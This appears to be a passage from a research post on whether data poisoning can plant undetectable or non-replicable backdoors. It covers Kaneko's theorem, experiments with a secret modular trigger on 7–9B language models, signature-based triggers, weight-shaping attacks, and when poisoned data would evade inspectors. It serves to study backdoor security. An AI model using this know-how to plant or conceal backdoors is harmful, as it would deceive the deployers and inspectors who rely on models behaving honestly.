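Kaneko compares hard-to-learn rules to digital signatures, but signatures are easy to check and hard to forge. If a poisoner somehow got the bank's own training to learn a signature check, the theorem would let a defender rebuild the check. The defender still couldn't sign anything, so the theorem doesn't rule out a non-replicable backdoor.

A signature check is not always hard to learn, either. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, a short calculation turns one signed message into a few candidates for the public key, and a second signed message identifies the correct one. A learner designed for ECDSA could therefore reconstruct the check from two examples. Software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum routinely uses this calculation to identify a transaction's sender.

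The bank would instead train a general network by gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps and needs each step to reduce the loss. Recognising valid signatures seems to offer no such steps, because a network that had learned most of the public key would be no better at it than one that had learned none.

Kaneko's main experiment shows what happens with a simpler rule of this kind. Each input is a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger rule is

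(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where the list w is the attacker's secret. In an easy version, only one position counts, so there are just 16 possible secrets. In the hard version, every wᵢ is random, so there are 2^160 of them, or about 10^48. Suppose a learner has found 15 of the 16 numbers in w and is off by one on the last. Its sum is then off by x₁₆, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,023, so its answers are right only about half the time. Being nearly right earns it nothing.

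Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were trained on up to 10,000 triggered examples. With the easy rule, they distinguished new triggered inputs from untriggered ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both the attacker's models and the defender's copies stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

Even with the hard rule, the models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule. A poisoner could probably use this to serve a fixed list of customers whose applications were in the training data, but could not serve new customers.

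The hard rule involves only 16 numbers, so it is not a full cryptographic problem, and Kaneko relies on it being difficult for gradient descent to learn. The experiment didn't include signatures, so failure on this rule is only indirect evidence about them. But it suggests that the obstacle is finding the rule through training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a few layers can be enough to implement a signature check, so a network may be able to compute one that training never produces.

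### Could a poisoner shape the weights?

Training never changes the first layer of a random-features network or of Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks, so poisoned data can't influence it. Fitting the output weights of a random-features network is typically a convex problem, the kind in which Farhadkhani and colleagues found poisoned data most powerful. But controlling those weights wouldn't help the poisoner, because the backdoor comes entirely from the first layer.

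A poisoner who could predict the bank's random numbers would know the first layer in advance, but that wouldn't be enough either. The attacker needs a first layer built around a known key, and an honest first layer almost certainly has no pancakes. The frozen layer of a deep network probably nearly erases some lists, but finding a good list is as hard for the poisoner as for any other outsider.

The sparse-direction attack is a closer call because it alters layers that do train. For one neuron, each example changes the weights by

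−η·e·h

where h is the layer's input and e is the error signal for that neuron. Suppose a triggered example has h = (1, 0, 2) and e = −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move by (0.05, 0, 0.1), in the direction of h. Many such examples push the weights along the average representation of triggered inputs, which is roughly what the secret direction does in Choudhary and colleagues' attack.

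A data poisoner can't add the random noise that Choudhary and colleagues use as camouflage. Without that noise, an inspector only has to look for an unusually strong direction, as many existing detectors do.

### Data that looks clean to every inspector

An attacker who controls only the data could plant a provably undetectable backdoor if they could build a poisoned data set with two properties. First, no efficient inspector could tell it from a clean one. Any model the bank honestly trained on it would then be white-box undetectable too, because an inspector who could recognise the model could recognise the data by training a model on it and inspecting the result. Second, honest training on the data would have to produce a working trigger.

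In Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' definition, the inspector has the training data as well as the model, so a backdoor stays hidden only if the data shows no sign of tampering. Existing poisoned data is far from meeting this requirement. Relabelled images look wrong to anyone who checks them, and a simple filter catches the nonsense texts of *Winter Soldier*. The batch-order attack uses only genuine examples, but the attacker has to choose which ones go into each batch, which a data poisoner can't do.

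There seems to be no published data-only backdoor with a proof that it is undetectable or non-replicable. Kaneko sorted earlier work by how the secret reaches the model and found no poisoning attack with cryptographic hardness. But no theorem rules out such an attack. Kaneko's result covers only secrets that enter through labels and leaves open what a poisoner could do by optimising the inputs.
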